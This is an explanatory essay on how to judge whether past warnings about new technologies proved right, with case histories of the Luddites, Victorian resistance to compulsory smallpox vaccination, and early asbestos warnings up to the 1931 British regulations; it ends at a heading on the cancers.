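# When public resistance to a new technology proved right, and what signalled it beforehand

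## What it means for resistance to have been right

Resistance to a new technology is opposition to its introduction or spread. It can come from workers, scientists, officials or the general public, and it usually includes a warning, which is a public claim that the technology will cause a stated harm, made before the question is settled. Some warnings have proved correct. Asbestos dust killed people who breathed it, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used as propellants in spray cans, damaged the ozone layer. Other warnings have proved wrong, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism.

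A reader who comes across a new warning about a technology does not know whether it will prove right. The technology is on sale or soon will be, and the evidence that would settle the argument may be decades away. Earlier disputes can help, but only if the reader has a fair way of deciding who was right in them.

### Four outcomes

A warning is a true warning if the harm it described proved real at the exposures that occurred, and a false alarm if that harm proved absent or negligible. People can heed or ignore either kind, so there are four possible outcomes.

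| | People heed it | People ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| True warning | The harm shrinks or never comes. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977. | The harm arrives. A British factory inspector reported injuries from asbestos dust in 1898; a century later asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the UK. |
| False alarm | Society pays for protection it did not need. In 1977 the United States decided to require a label on the sweetener saccharin, as a suspected cause of cancer. | Little changes. Health agencies went on recommending the MMR vaccine. |

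The examples in the top row come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of fourteen histories of hazards. Those in the bottom row come from Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review of 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of overreacting. Hansen and Tickner count a case as a regulatory false positive, which belongs in the bottom left cell, only if a government took measures to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk was not there.

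Real events fit the table loosely, because part of the public may act on an alarm that the authorities ignore. The alarm over the MMR vaccine was false and no regulator acted on it, but many British parents avoided the vaccine, and vaccination rates fell for a time.

Acting on a false alarm is also a more visible mistake than failing to act on a sound warning. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur looked for early signs that distinguish the two. He notes that officials who act on a false alarm waste money, frighten people and lose credibility they will need for the next risk. These effects show up quickly. In the preface to the collection edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), the agency's director observed that the consequences of failing to act are vaguer, fall on no one in particular and usually come later. An official who leaves a harmful product on sale may therefore have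 retired before people start dying from it.

Many disputes fit none of the four cells because nobody has settled them. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner placed about a third of their cases in this unsettled group, including whether mobile phones cause brain tumours. It is hard to show that something is harmless. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A lack of evidence may also only mean that nobody looked. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, one of the concluding chapters of the 2001 volume, gives the example of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). After vets identified it in British cattle in 1986, the government kept citing the absence of evidence for various dangers. Cows do pass the disease to their calves, but the government's researchers did not start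 testing for this until 1989.

### What vindication requires

Objectors were right only if the harm was real, it occurred at the exposures that people or wildlife actually had, and their reason for objecting was at least roughly correct.

Exposure matters most in disputes over chemicals. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) catalogues warnings that the council considers baseless. One of the council's main complaints is that campaigners assume that results from rodents fed huge doses of a substance also hold for people who eat traces of it. The principle is sound, whatever one thinks of the individual cases. Hansen and Tickner reject much of what such catalogues contain, but they too call a risk real only where there is both a hazard and exposure to it.

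Judging whether a warning was right requires knowing exactly what harm it predicted. Acid rain is an example. Two books of the 1990s dismissed it as little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. In 1996 the US government's research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid deposition had hurt some very sensitive ones, above all high-altitude spruce and fir in the East. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk on that evidence. A campaigner who had warned of damage to mountain spruce was plainly right, while one who had warned that the country's forests were dying was much less right, so the two warnings should be judged separately.

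Requiring resistance to have been right for roughly the right reason excludes lucky guesses. In 1854 most British medical authorities believed that contaminated air spread cholera. A Londoner who wanted the sewers cleaned because they smelled would have supported a useful reform on the basis of a mistaken theory, but that theory gave no reason to suspect the drinking water, the actual cause. BSE is a harder case. In the late 1980s the British public learned with revulsion that farmers were feeding cattle on offal and bodily wastes. The European Environment Agency's editors think that avoiding such feed would have limited the epidemic considerably, and they count this in favour of public intuition. That seems generous, because people who felt revulsion weren't identifying a disease, so their reaction was barely a warning, and people feel the same way about plenty of food that does them no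 harm.

A warning can be roughly right without predicting every harm. The inspector who warned about asbestos dust in 1898 could not have foreseen that it also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, which came as a surprise some sixty years later. But she correctly blamed airborne dust for injuring workers.

### Right about the harm, right to stop it

An objector can be correct about a technology's harm and still be wrong that it should have been stopped, because whether to stop it also depends on what the technology is good for and what people would use instead.

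X-rays injured people from the start, with the first reports in 1896, but doctors had good reason to keep using them. By the 1950s, shops were using X-rays to fit children's shoes, and practitioners were using radiation to remove unwanted hair. The international body for radiological protection responded with a rule that any exposure must be justified by a benefit. The same hazard could therefore be acceptable in a hospital but not in a shoe shop.

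Diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, had hardly any benefit to justify its risks. Trials in 1953 showed that it did not work in certain groups of mothers. Doctors kept prescribing it until researchers found a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, and bans came twenty to thirty years after the trials. When a drug does not work, a modest suspicion of harm should be enough reason to stop using it.

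The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in a 1965 lecture, which the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* discusses, that the evidence needed to act on a warning depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since a mistake would do no great harm. He would want fair evidence before making a factory replace a suspect oil, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they like.

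The alternatives to a technology can weaken or strengthen the case for resisting it. MTBE, which refiners added to petrol when they removed lead, persisted in groundwater and spoiled its taste and smell. With cured meat, a partial remedy turned out to be better than a ban. Scientists in the 1970s found that nitrites, the preservatives in bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. The American Council on Science and Health lists nitrites among its unfounded scares. Hansen and Tickner see the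 case as sensible management of a trade-off, and the monitoring results support their view.

The Economist's *Pessimism v progress* argues that a backlash against a technology often ends in rules that make it tolerable, such as those requiring seat belts and catalytic converters. Critics were right that cars killed people, but that did not make them right to want cars off the road.

### Who objected

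"Public resistance" covers people who know very different things. Workers often see an illness first. Those who handled asbestos and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals) noticed a pattern of ill health before regulators accepted it. Their experience could also mislead them. Some asbestos workers cited the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party as evidence that the dust was safe, overlooking those who were absent because they were sick or had died. The European Environment Agency calls this error the "pensioners' party fallacy".

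Several of the most famous warnings came from scientists and officials. Senior public health scientists objected to leaded petrol in 1925, and two chemists first described how CFCs could destroy ozone. In the 1970s the US Department of Agriculture kept sheep with scrapie, a brain disease related to BSE, out of food and animal feed, which may have helped the country avoid BSE. These people were experts doing their jobs, with no protest movement behind them, so their record is weak evidence of whether the public has good instincts about technology.

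Competitors benefit from a rival's troubles, but what they say can still be true. Citizens are harder to classify. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) attacked the insecticide DDT, had scientific training and wrote with great technical command. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, he nevertheless counts her as a citizen because she was not doing research at a scientific institution. Religious critics may hold that a practice is wrong in itself. No later measurement could confirm or refute that, so it is not a warning in the sense used above. A single movement can include several of these groups, as the campaign against compulsory vaccination in nineteenth-century Britain did.

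Some opposition is inertia, which comes from habit, lost income or dislike of change rather than evidence of harm. Commentators have long been tempted to treat all resistance this way. The essay *Technophobia* criticises the recurring habit of treating people's reactions to new machines as symptoms of pathology. The criticism is fair, because calling an objection a phobia assumes there was nothing to fear. Motives are also a poor guide to whether an objection is correct. A worker who resents a new process because it threatens his wages may still be right that its fumes are harmful.

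### Judging before the outcome

The base rate is the share of all warnings in a defined group that proved true. According to *False alarms and close calls*, only about one in four American tornado warnings in 2003 proved correct. Few people would want the warnings to stop, because an hour in the cellar is a small inconvenience compared with a tornado that can kill people who weren't warned. A low base rate therefore doesn't justify ignoring warnings unless one also knows how much harm false alarms and missed warnings do.

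A base rate describes the whole group, but we usually know more about a particular case. A sign is a feature of a dispute, visible at the time, that is more common with true warnings than with false alarms. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is with true warnings. If a sign appears with 60% of true warnings and 20% of false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 3. If one warning in four is true, the odds that a given warning is true are 1 to 3. Finding the sign multiplies those odds by 3, which makes them even.

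Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. It leads us to judge too harshly both those who raised false alarms and those who ignored true warnings. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died as a result of the programme, and the epidemic never came. The programme looks like panic now, but the strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and as far as the experts knew, every new strain had been followed by a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which seems wise today. His colleagues reasonably replied that many people would already be sick by the time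 the vaccine reached them.

With true warnings, the bias comes from how people look for them. The European Environment Agency asked each author in its 2001 collection to identify the first credible scientific warning of a harm that everyone now accepts. Someone who works backwards from a known disaster will nearly always find an early warning. The editors rightly wanted judgements in "the spirit of the times", but few people search the archives for early warnings about things that turned out fine.

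The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify action before proof is complete. German policymakers developed it in the 1970s in response to dying forests. Its best-known form is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Because the Rio wording covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures, it is narrower than the American Council on Science and Health's reading of the principle, which is that any product whose risks nobody can rule out should be forbidden.

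The physician John Snow's advice during the London cholera outbreak of 1854 is a persuasive example of the precautionary principle. Nearly all of the 83 people who had died around Golden Square in the first days had drunk from the Broad Street pump. The Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory that water carried the disease, and the microbe was not identified for another thirty years. But removing the pump handle would only inconvenience the neighbours if Snow was wrong, while leaving it on would kill people if he was right. The authorities removed it. The decision would have been a good one even if the water had proved clean, so a precaution can be sound even when the warning behind it is false. Most technologies are much harder to give up than a pump handle, and the principle is less helpful in those cases. The European Environment Agency's working definition requires "an appropriate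 strength of scientific evidence", which has to be determined case by case.

### Lists chosen by outcome

Much popular argument about technology rests on lists of cases. The American Council on Science and Health describes 27 scares and concludes that activists and the media have manipulated the public with hypothetical risks. The European Environment Agency described fourteen hazards that governments had once regarded as harmless, and concluded that governments should act sooner. It invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but judged none of them suitable. The second volume of its report, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added a chapter on false alarms, though most of its cases are again missed warnings. The American council lists DDT as a scare, while the European agency lists it as a neglected warning.

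Neither list can show how often warnings are right, because the compilers chose cases by outcome. If the public heard 100 warnings and 30 were true, one author could fill a book with 27 of the false warnings and another could fill one with 14 of the true ones, and both books could be accurate. The same two books could have appeared if 70 of the warnings had been true.

Selection bias is easy to miss when it comes from an ordinary phrase. Feifer (2018), writing in the *Washington Post*, judged that the track record of technological fear-mongering was "not strong". He had spent years reading old predictions of doom for Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics, and the predictions concerned dozens of innovations "now taken for granted". That phrase excludes products that harmed people and left the market, such as leaded petrol and the shoe-shop X-ray machine, so the list covers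 only technologies that survived.

A fairer test takes a list drawn up before the outcomes were clear and follows every case on it. Mazur did this with 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. According to Resources for the Future, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid. But Lawless collected only public controversies, so the test leaves out any warning, true or false, that never became one.

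## Machine-breaking and compulsory vaccination in nineteenth-century Britain

Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and the north, smashed machines they believed were ruining their trades. Later in the century, thousands of British parents paid fines, and some went to prison, rather than have their babies vaccinated against smallpox. Parliament overruled both movements but eventually gave way to the opponents of vaccination. The Luddites don't deserve their reputation for plain ignorance, and the opponents of vaccination only partly deserve it.

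### The Luddites

The machine-breakers, or Luddites, took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had broken two knitting frames in 1779. Most were skilled men. Framework-knitters around Nottingham made stockings on hand-worked frames, and croppers in Yorkshire trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. Many had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades that had once had some legal protection. They warned that machines able to match the output of several workers would make this training worthless and take away their living. Their warning was mostly about their own trades rather than British wages in general.

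Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article comparing Luddism with present-day fears about AI and jobs, reproduces a poster from early 1812. It offered £200, about £12,500 in today's money, for information about the armed, masked men who had entered the house of George Ball, a framework-knitter near Nottingham, beaten him and broken five stocking frames. The government sent around 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to argue that only absolute want could have driven honest people to such acts, but the measures passed by overwhelming majorities.

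Transformer attributes the Luddites' complete defeat to their small numbers, since there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, while millions of people stood to gain from cheaper cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on workers' lack of power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. When 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, the police intervened and the strikers went to gaol. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, the government then gave up all attempts to regulate wages. Either explanation accounts for the defeat, but neither is evidence about whether the Luddites' warning was correct.

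### What happened to the weavers

The best wage records come from a neighbouring trade, hand-loom cotton weaving. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, compared the earnings of weavers and building labourers in Lancashire. Around 1770 both groups earned about the same. During the wars with France, weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers. By the middle of the nineteenth century, labourers earned three to four times as much as weavers, whose earnings had fallen to bare subsistence. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the steepest fall came early, when weavers' real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) more than halved between 1806 and 1820. At its peak the trade employed nearly a quarter of a million people.

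Skilled hand workers were therefore right to fear for their incomes, but it is less clear that they were right to blame machines. In 1813 there were only about 2,400 power looms, against some 200,000 hand looms. *The Industrial Revolution* concludes from this that machinery did not cause the early distress, and adds that weavers' wages had fallen so low that employers had little reason to buy power looms. Allen blames the power loom for the collapse, which he dates mainly to the years after Waterloo. The two accounts are reasonably compatible. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so the boom had drawn in thousands of newcomers, which probably made the trade vulnerable before power looms became common. The power loom then prevented any recovery.

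The first commercially successful power loom was slower than a good hand weaver, so a sensible observer could easily have missed the danger. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It was still profitable because weavers' wages were unusually high, the factory could run for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who operated the looms earned less than hand weavers. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, the loom would have needed a speed of about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, which it did not reach until 1822. By 1860 it was running at 200.

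Recent experience with spinning machines was also reassuring. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Workers rioted against the machines in 1779 and then stopped. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought they stopped because weaving had absorbed the displaced spinners. Many economists of the day inferred that machinery would do as little harm everywhere. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably influenced by the weavers' misery, which he saw as a member of Parliament.

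Even the loss of hand spinning, which economists saw as a reassuring precedent, had caused more hardship than they believed. Most hand spinners were women working at home, and when the work disappeared, many farm labourers had to support their families without their wives' earnings. Allen quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who in the 1820s found Cotswold villages where women and girls had lost this work and had nothing to replace it.

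### Engels' pause

The weavers' losses brought other workers little gain in the first few decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, just as that period was ending.

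Allen explains the pause in wage growth with a model in which investment comes out of the income of property owners. New machines raised the demand for capital, so the return on capital climbed from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output. On this account, the pause was part of the process that later made workers richer, though too late for those whose working lives fell within it.

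Other economic historians dispute parts of this. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the winners. Some blame bad harvests, the wars and tariffs on imported grain rather than machines. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but finds that their share of national income changed little. Both can be true because the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. Crafts's finding weakens the claim that employers kept the gains, but not the claim that living standards stagnated. Clark's challenge is more serious because he denies the stagnation.

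The pessimists have strong evidence for cotton workers in particular. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, a study of the industry in north-west England from 1806 to 1850, adjusts factory wages for the towns' high rents and poor sanitation, which removes up to a quarter of the gains made by 1850. When the remaining hand-loom weavers are included, living standards in the industry show an improvement only in the 1840s.

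Real wages later rose enormously. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that they grew on average in Britain and America from 1840 until the 1970s. A prediction that machines would permanently impoverish working people would have been badly wrong. But a cropper who was 25 in 1812 would have been 53 when this growth began, so he could have been right to be pessimistic about his own prospects. Skilled workers had good evidence about what was happening to their trade and almost none about what their grandchildren would earn. Their evidence strongly supported helping displaced workers, but was only a weak argument for keeping the machines out.

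### Smallpox and the law

In 1798 the physician Edward Jenner published evidence that infection with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protects people against smallpox. The practice of deliberately infecting people with cowpox, called vaccination, spread quickly. In 1853 Parliament made vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales, and acts in 1867 and 1871 tightened enforcement. Parents who refused could be fined repeatedly for the same child.

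Opponents founded the Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League in London in 1867, and *The Victorian Anti-Vaccination Movement*, an article in *The Atlantic*, mentions riots in several towns. Resistance centred on Leicester, where tens of thousands of people marched against the law in 1885 and infant vaccination almost stopped. The protesters made two testable claims, that vaccination did not prevent smallpox and that it caused other diseases. They also argued that the state had no right to impose it.

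In 1889 the government appointed the Royal Commission on Vaccination, which heard 187 witnesses, many of them opponents, and delivered its final report in 1896. The commission's *A Report on Vaccination and Its Results* details recent epidemics in six towns, where smallpox killed 822 of 2,321 unvaccinated patients (35.4%) and 461 of 8,744 others (5.2%). The second group included everyone whose vaccination was doubtful, which will have made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

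Most of the smallpox patients had been vaccinated, including about nine in ten in Sheffield, and opponents could present this as proof that vaccination had failed. But roughly 98% of Sheffield's population was vaccinated, so even a very good vaccine would have left many vaccinated people among the sick. It is more useful to compare infection rates. After correcting for people who got vaccinated during the epidemic, the commissioners found that 1.55% of vaccinated residents had caught smallpox, against 7.5% of the unvaccinated.

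The best objection to these figures was that unvaccinated families were poorer and so more likely to fall ill and die. The Royal Commission on Vaccination met it by looking inside houses where someone already had smallpox. In Warrington, the investigating doctor reported that vaccinated and unvaccinated people in these houses belonged to the same families and ate the same food. The percentages who caught the disease in five towns were:

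| Town | Under ten, vaccinated | Under ten, unvaccinated | Ten and over, vaccinated | Ten and over, unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 7.9 | 67.6 | 28.3 | 53.6 |
| Warrington | 4.4 | 54.5 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
| Dewsbury | 10.2 | 50.8 | 27.7 | 53.4 |
| Leicester | 2.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 47.6 |
| Gloucester | 8.8 | 46.3 | 32.2 | 50.0 |

The gap is widest among young children, who had been vaccinated most recently. A vaccine whose protection fades would produce that pattern, but poverty would not, because it affects older children too. The commissioners concluded that protection was strongest for nine or ten years and that people needed revaccination. Jenner had believed that one vaccination protected for life, so the medical side had also made an important mistake.

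Leicester's campaigners had a better case when they argued for other precautions. The town relied on prompt reporting of cases and isolation in hospital, and its epidemic of 1892–93 produced 357 cases and 21 deaths. Gloucester, where vaccination had also lapsed, had 1,979 cases and 434 deaths in 1895–96. Isolation can't explain the whole difference. Among adults over twenty, whose vaccination histories were probably similar in the two towns, smallpox killed 14% of patients in Gloucester and 2.2% in Leicester, which suggests that Leicester's epidemic was milder. The Royal Commission on Vaccination also noted that most Leicester adults had been vaccinated before the practice lapsed. It recommended adding isolation to vaccination but refused to rely on isolation alone.

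### The objection that was correct

For most of the century, vaccinators worked from arm to arm. They opened the blister on a recently vaccinated child, usually on the eighth day, and transferred the fluid, called lymph, to the next child. If the first child had syphilis, perhaps inherited and not yet visible, the second could catch it.

Many parents feared that vaccination could give their children syphilis, and for years the medical profession told them it could not. In 1853 a Bavarian doctor was tried for infecting infants this way. Three years later the Board of Health in London wrote to doctors throughout Britain to ask whether they had seen such a case. Almost all the leaders of the profession were incredulous, and the board concluded that there was no proof. Later, 46 of 63 children in Rivalta, Italy, reportedly caught the disease from one source of lymph, and opponents of vaccination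 in London distributed a handbill about it. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Paddington* dismissed fears that this could happen in England, since the survey of doctors had found no cases. In 1871 a vaccinator in Leeds infected two of six people with lymph from a child who did not yet show signs of syphilis.

A survey of experienced doctors can show that an event is rare, but not that it is impossible. When the Royal Commission on Vaccination reviewed the episode, it reasoned that the doctors of 1856 had been mistaken, but that a danger nearly all of them had missed must have been extremely uncommon. Later evidence supports this. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Kensington* for 1887 cites an official estimate of less than one case of syphilis per million vaccinations. The commission's doctors traced 25 of the 26 non-fatal cases of suspected syphilis that people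 sent it, and found some grounds for suspicion in only one.

Other infections were a greater danger. Between 1881 and 1889 doctors in England and Wales certified 476 deaths as connected with vaccination, or one for every 14,000 or so infants vaccinated. About half of such deaths were from erysipelas, a bacterial infection of the skin. The total of 476 is rough, because some of these children would have caught erysipelas anyway and some deaths caused by vaccination went unrecorded. The risk was real, though small compared with that of smallpox. Official confidence about syphilis can't have encouraged parents to believe reassurances about this risk.

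Opponents then took a sound point much too far by blaming vaccination for a national rise in infant deaths from syphilis. The Royal Commission on Vaccination checked this against Leicester, where vaccination had collapsed. Between the mid-1860s and the mid-1880s, these deaths rose by about 25% in England and Wales and by 69% in Leicester, so vaccination could not have been driving the increase. Still, the campaigners had identified a real way for the procedure to cause harm, while the later claim about the MMR vaccine had no such basis.

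Calves do not carry syphilis, so vaccinating with lymph grown on calves removed the risk of transmitting it. Fresh calf lymph was hard to store and transport, but in the 1890s the bacteriologist Monckton Copeman found that glycerine preserved it and tended to kill other microbes in it. The Royal Commission on Vaccination wanted further tests of glycerine, but it put calf lymph first among its proposed safeguards and said that no parent should have to accept anything else. By 1898 Britain was abandoning the arm-to-arm method. Calf lymph did not prevent erysipelas, against which the commission recommended sterilised instruments, clean dressings and vaccination at home.

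The protesters' share of the credit for this change is uncertain, but one of their opponents gave them most of it. The *Report on the sanitary condition of the City of London* for 1897 complains that calf lymph had been "forced upon the Legislature chiefly by platform agitators" and that experienced doctors still preferred the old method. On the narrow question of safety, the agitators were right to prefer calf lymph.

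### The conscience clause

By then compulsion was failing in the places that most resisted it. Courts had fined more than 11,000 people in about ten years and sent 115 to prison. Local boards of guardians were responsible for prosecutions, and some districts elected guardians who promised not to prosecute. The guardians of Keighley in Yorkshire went to prison for refusing to prosecute and kept refusing after their release. Of 620 districts that answered an inquiry from the Royal Commission on Vaccination, 122 were not enforcing the law, though 46 of those said they were waiting for the commission's report.

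The commissioners judged that repeated fines turned parents into local martyrs and probably reduced the number of vaccinated children. They proposed to exempt parents who sincerely objected while keeping the penalty for those who didn't bother. Four members wanted to end compulsion altogether. Parliament adopted an exemption in 1898. Parents had to apply to a magistrate for a certificate, which gave working-class and lower-middle-class objectors some relief from the fines (*Class, Gender, and the Conscientious Objector to Vaccination, 1898–1907*, 2013). McPherson considers in *War of conscience* (2021) that the clause in effect nullified the law of 1853. In 1907 Parliament made the exemption quick and easy to obtain, and vaccination was only nominally compulsory from then until 1946.

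## Asbestos, from the first warning in 1898 to the bans

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid and are flexible enough to spin into yarn. Manufacturers began using them on a large scale in the late nineteenth century, mainly for fireproofing and insulating boilers and pipes. To make yarn, workers crushed, sifted and carded the mineral (combed its fibres straight), which filled the workrooms with dust.

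In 1898 Adelaide Anderson, who led Britain's women factory inspectors, visited an asbestos works with her colleague Lucy Deane. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998), a history of Britain's first asbestos regulations, quotes their reports. Anderson saw almost no attempt to keep the dust down. Workers did by hand what machines could have done, and the rooms had no ventilation. The department's medical inspector, Thomas Legge, examined the dust under a microscope, and Deane described the particles as "sharp, glass-like, jagged". Where they hung in the air in any quantity, she wrote, the effects "have been found to be injurious".

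This counted as evidence because it linked a plausible cause to actual illness. Anderson wrote that the inspectors had singled out certain dusty trades partly because doctors had attributed injuries of the lungs and bronchial tubes to the work. But she described four trades together, so a reader could not tell how many of the sick had worked with asbestos. The European Environment Agency calls Deane's report the first clear and credible warning. Bartrip thinks such judgements rely heavily on hindsight, and he has a point about the word "clear", because Anderson's remarks on asbestos in the following year's report took up less than six lines of 536 pages.

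### One patient and forty workers

In 1899 the London physician Montague Murray treated a man of 33 who had worked in an asbestos carding room. The patient told him that ten people had worked there when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. The man died in 1900. Murray found heavy scarring in his lungs and no sign of tuberculosis. *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) recounts that Murray also found spicules of asbestos in the tissue.

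Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee on compensation for industrial diseases. The Independent quotes him as saying he had heard that factories now took trouble to keep people from inhaling the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. Both this and the story of the dead workmates were hearsay, but the employer's wage books and the death registers could have confirmed or refuted the story. The inspectors who took up the subject in 1928 knew nothing of the case beyond Murray's testimony, so apparently nobody had checked those records.

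The Home Office, the ministry responsible for factories, studied 40 asbestos workers in 1910–11 and found no evidence of a serious hazard. In 1912 a professor in Sheffield exposed guinea pigs to the dust for the Home Office, and their lungs showed mild scarring. According to Bartrip, another inquiry in 1917 found nothing new, and the department never published the results.

Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, surveyed the dusty trades for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He reported in *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades (Inorganic Dusts)* (1918) that American life insurers generally declined asbestos workers "on account of the assumed health-injurious conditions" of the industry. The word "assumed" suggests that insurers based their decision on the dust itself rather than on deaths among their policyholders. They also had reason to refuse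 on thin evidence, since turning away a healthy man lost them only his premiums, while insuring a dying man meant paying out the whole policy.

### Scarred lungs

In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke testified at the inquest on Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale. He blamed asbestos for the lung scarring that killed her. Four years later a Glasgow hospital admitted an asbestos worker with scarred lungs and no tuberculosis, and the Home Office sent Edward Merewether, one of its medical inspectors, to find out whether the asbestos work and the scarring were connected.

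*Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) explains how asbestosis develops. Scar tissue grows between the air sacs wherever inhaled dust settles. Older scars contract as new ones form, and together they slowly constrict the working lung. People have far more lung than they need for ordinary activity, so they notice nothing until the scars have used up the reserve. By then the damage is extensive, and it progresses faster afterward.

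Merewether examined 363 of the roughly 2,200 people in Britain who worked daily with almost pure asbestos, after leaving out 11 whose earlier jobs might have affected the results. He found definite lung scarring in 95 of them.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With scarred lungs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
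| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Lung scarring was more common with heavier dust as well as with more years of work. Among people with 10 to 14 years' service, about 49% of those in the dustiest jobs had scarred lungs, compared with about 7% of those in spinning and similar work, where the air was cleaner. Age and sex made no apparent difference. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the dust.

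Merewether had chosen long-serving workers, and he estimated that the true rate in these parts of the industry was a little under one in eight. Even that was probably too low, because all but one of the people he examined were at work that day, and the sickest had already left. Lily Hemsley, whose death an MP raised in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1929), had left a Leeds asbestos factory four years before she died of scarred lungs, so a survey of the workforce would have missed her.

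The figures also help explain why the 1910–11 study had been so reassuring. Most asbestos workers in 1928 had worked in the trade for less than five years, and Merewether found no definite scarring from asbestos in anyone who had worked for so short a time. The industry was even younger in 1910, so a group of 40 may have included very few people who had worked long enough to be visibly ill. Merewether and Price add that doctors could mistake the disease for tuberculosis, and that researchers had concentrated on silica, the dust they already knew to be dangerous.

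### The regulations of 1931

The government acted quickly after receiving this report. Regulations in force from March 1932 required factories to extract dust at its source or, failing that, to provide breathing apparatus. Merewether expected the disease to decline greatly within about a decade. Legge, by then medical adviser to the trade unions, thought the rules might almost eliminate it.

They were wrong partly because the rules set the dust limit too high. A committee of two inspectors and three industry representatives had decided that factories needed to control dust only where it exceeded the level in ordinary spinning, which they called the "dust datum". Merewether had written that prevention required less dust than in spinning. The spinners he studied did get scarred lungs, and by about the fifteenth year of work their rate was high too. At the level the committee chose, people still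 fell ill but took longer to do so. The unions asked for the rules to cover spinning, but the Home Office refused because it thought this unnecessary and expected employers to object.

The rules also applied only in factories. They exempted occasional exposure and work on board ships, where men fitted and tore out insulation in confined spaces. The unions had asked for compulsory ventilation during ship refits, but officials considered it impractical.

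Bartrip defends the regulations on the grounds that deaths fell relative to the size of the industry. Inspectors recorded 18 deaths from asbestosis in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while Britain's use of raw asbestos had grown more than sevenfold. The rules probably made factory work safer. But asbestosis takes decades to kill, so the deaths in 1957 resulted from dust inhaled in the 1930s and 1940s, and dividing them by the tonnage used in 1957 makes the industry look safer than it was. The count also leaves out deaths from cancers caused by asbestos. *Protecting the workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) cites official estimates that by 1991 asbestos was causing over 1,000 British deaths a year from mesothelioma and perhaps as many again from lung cancer.

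### The cancers

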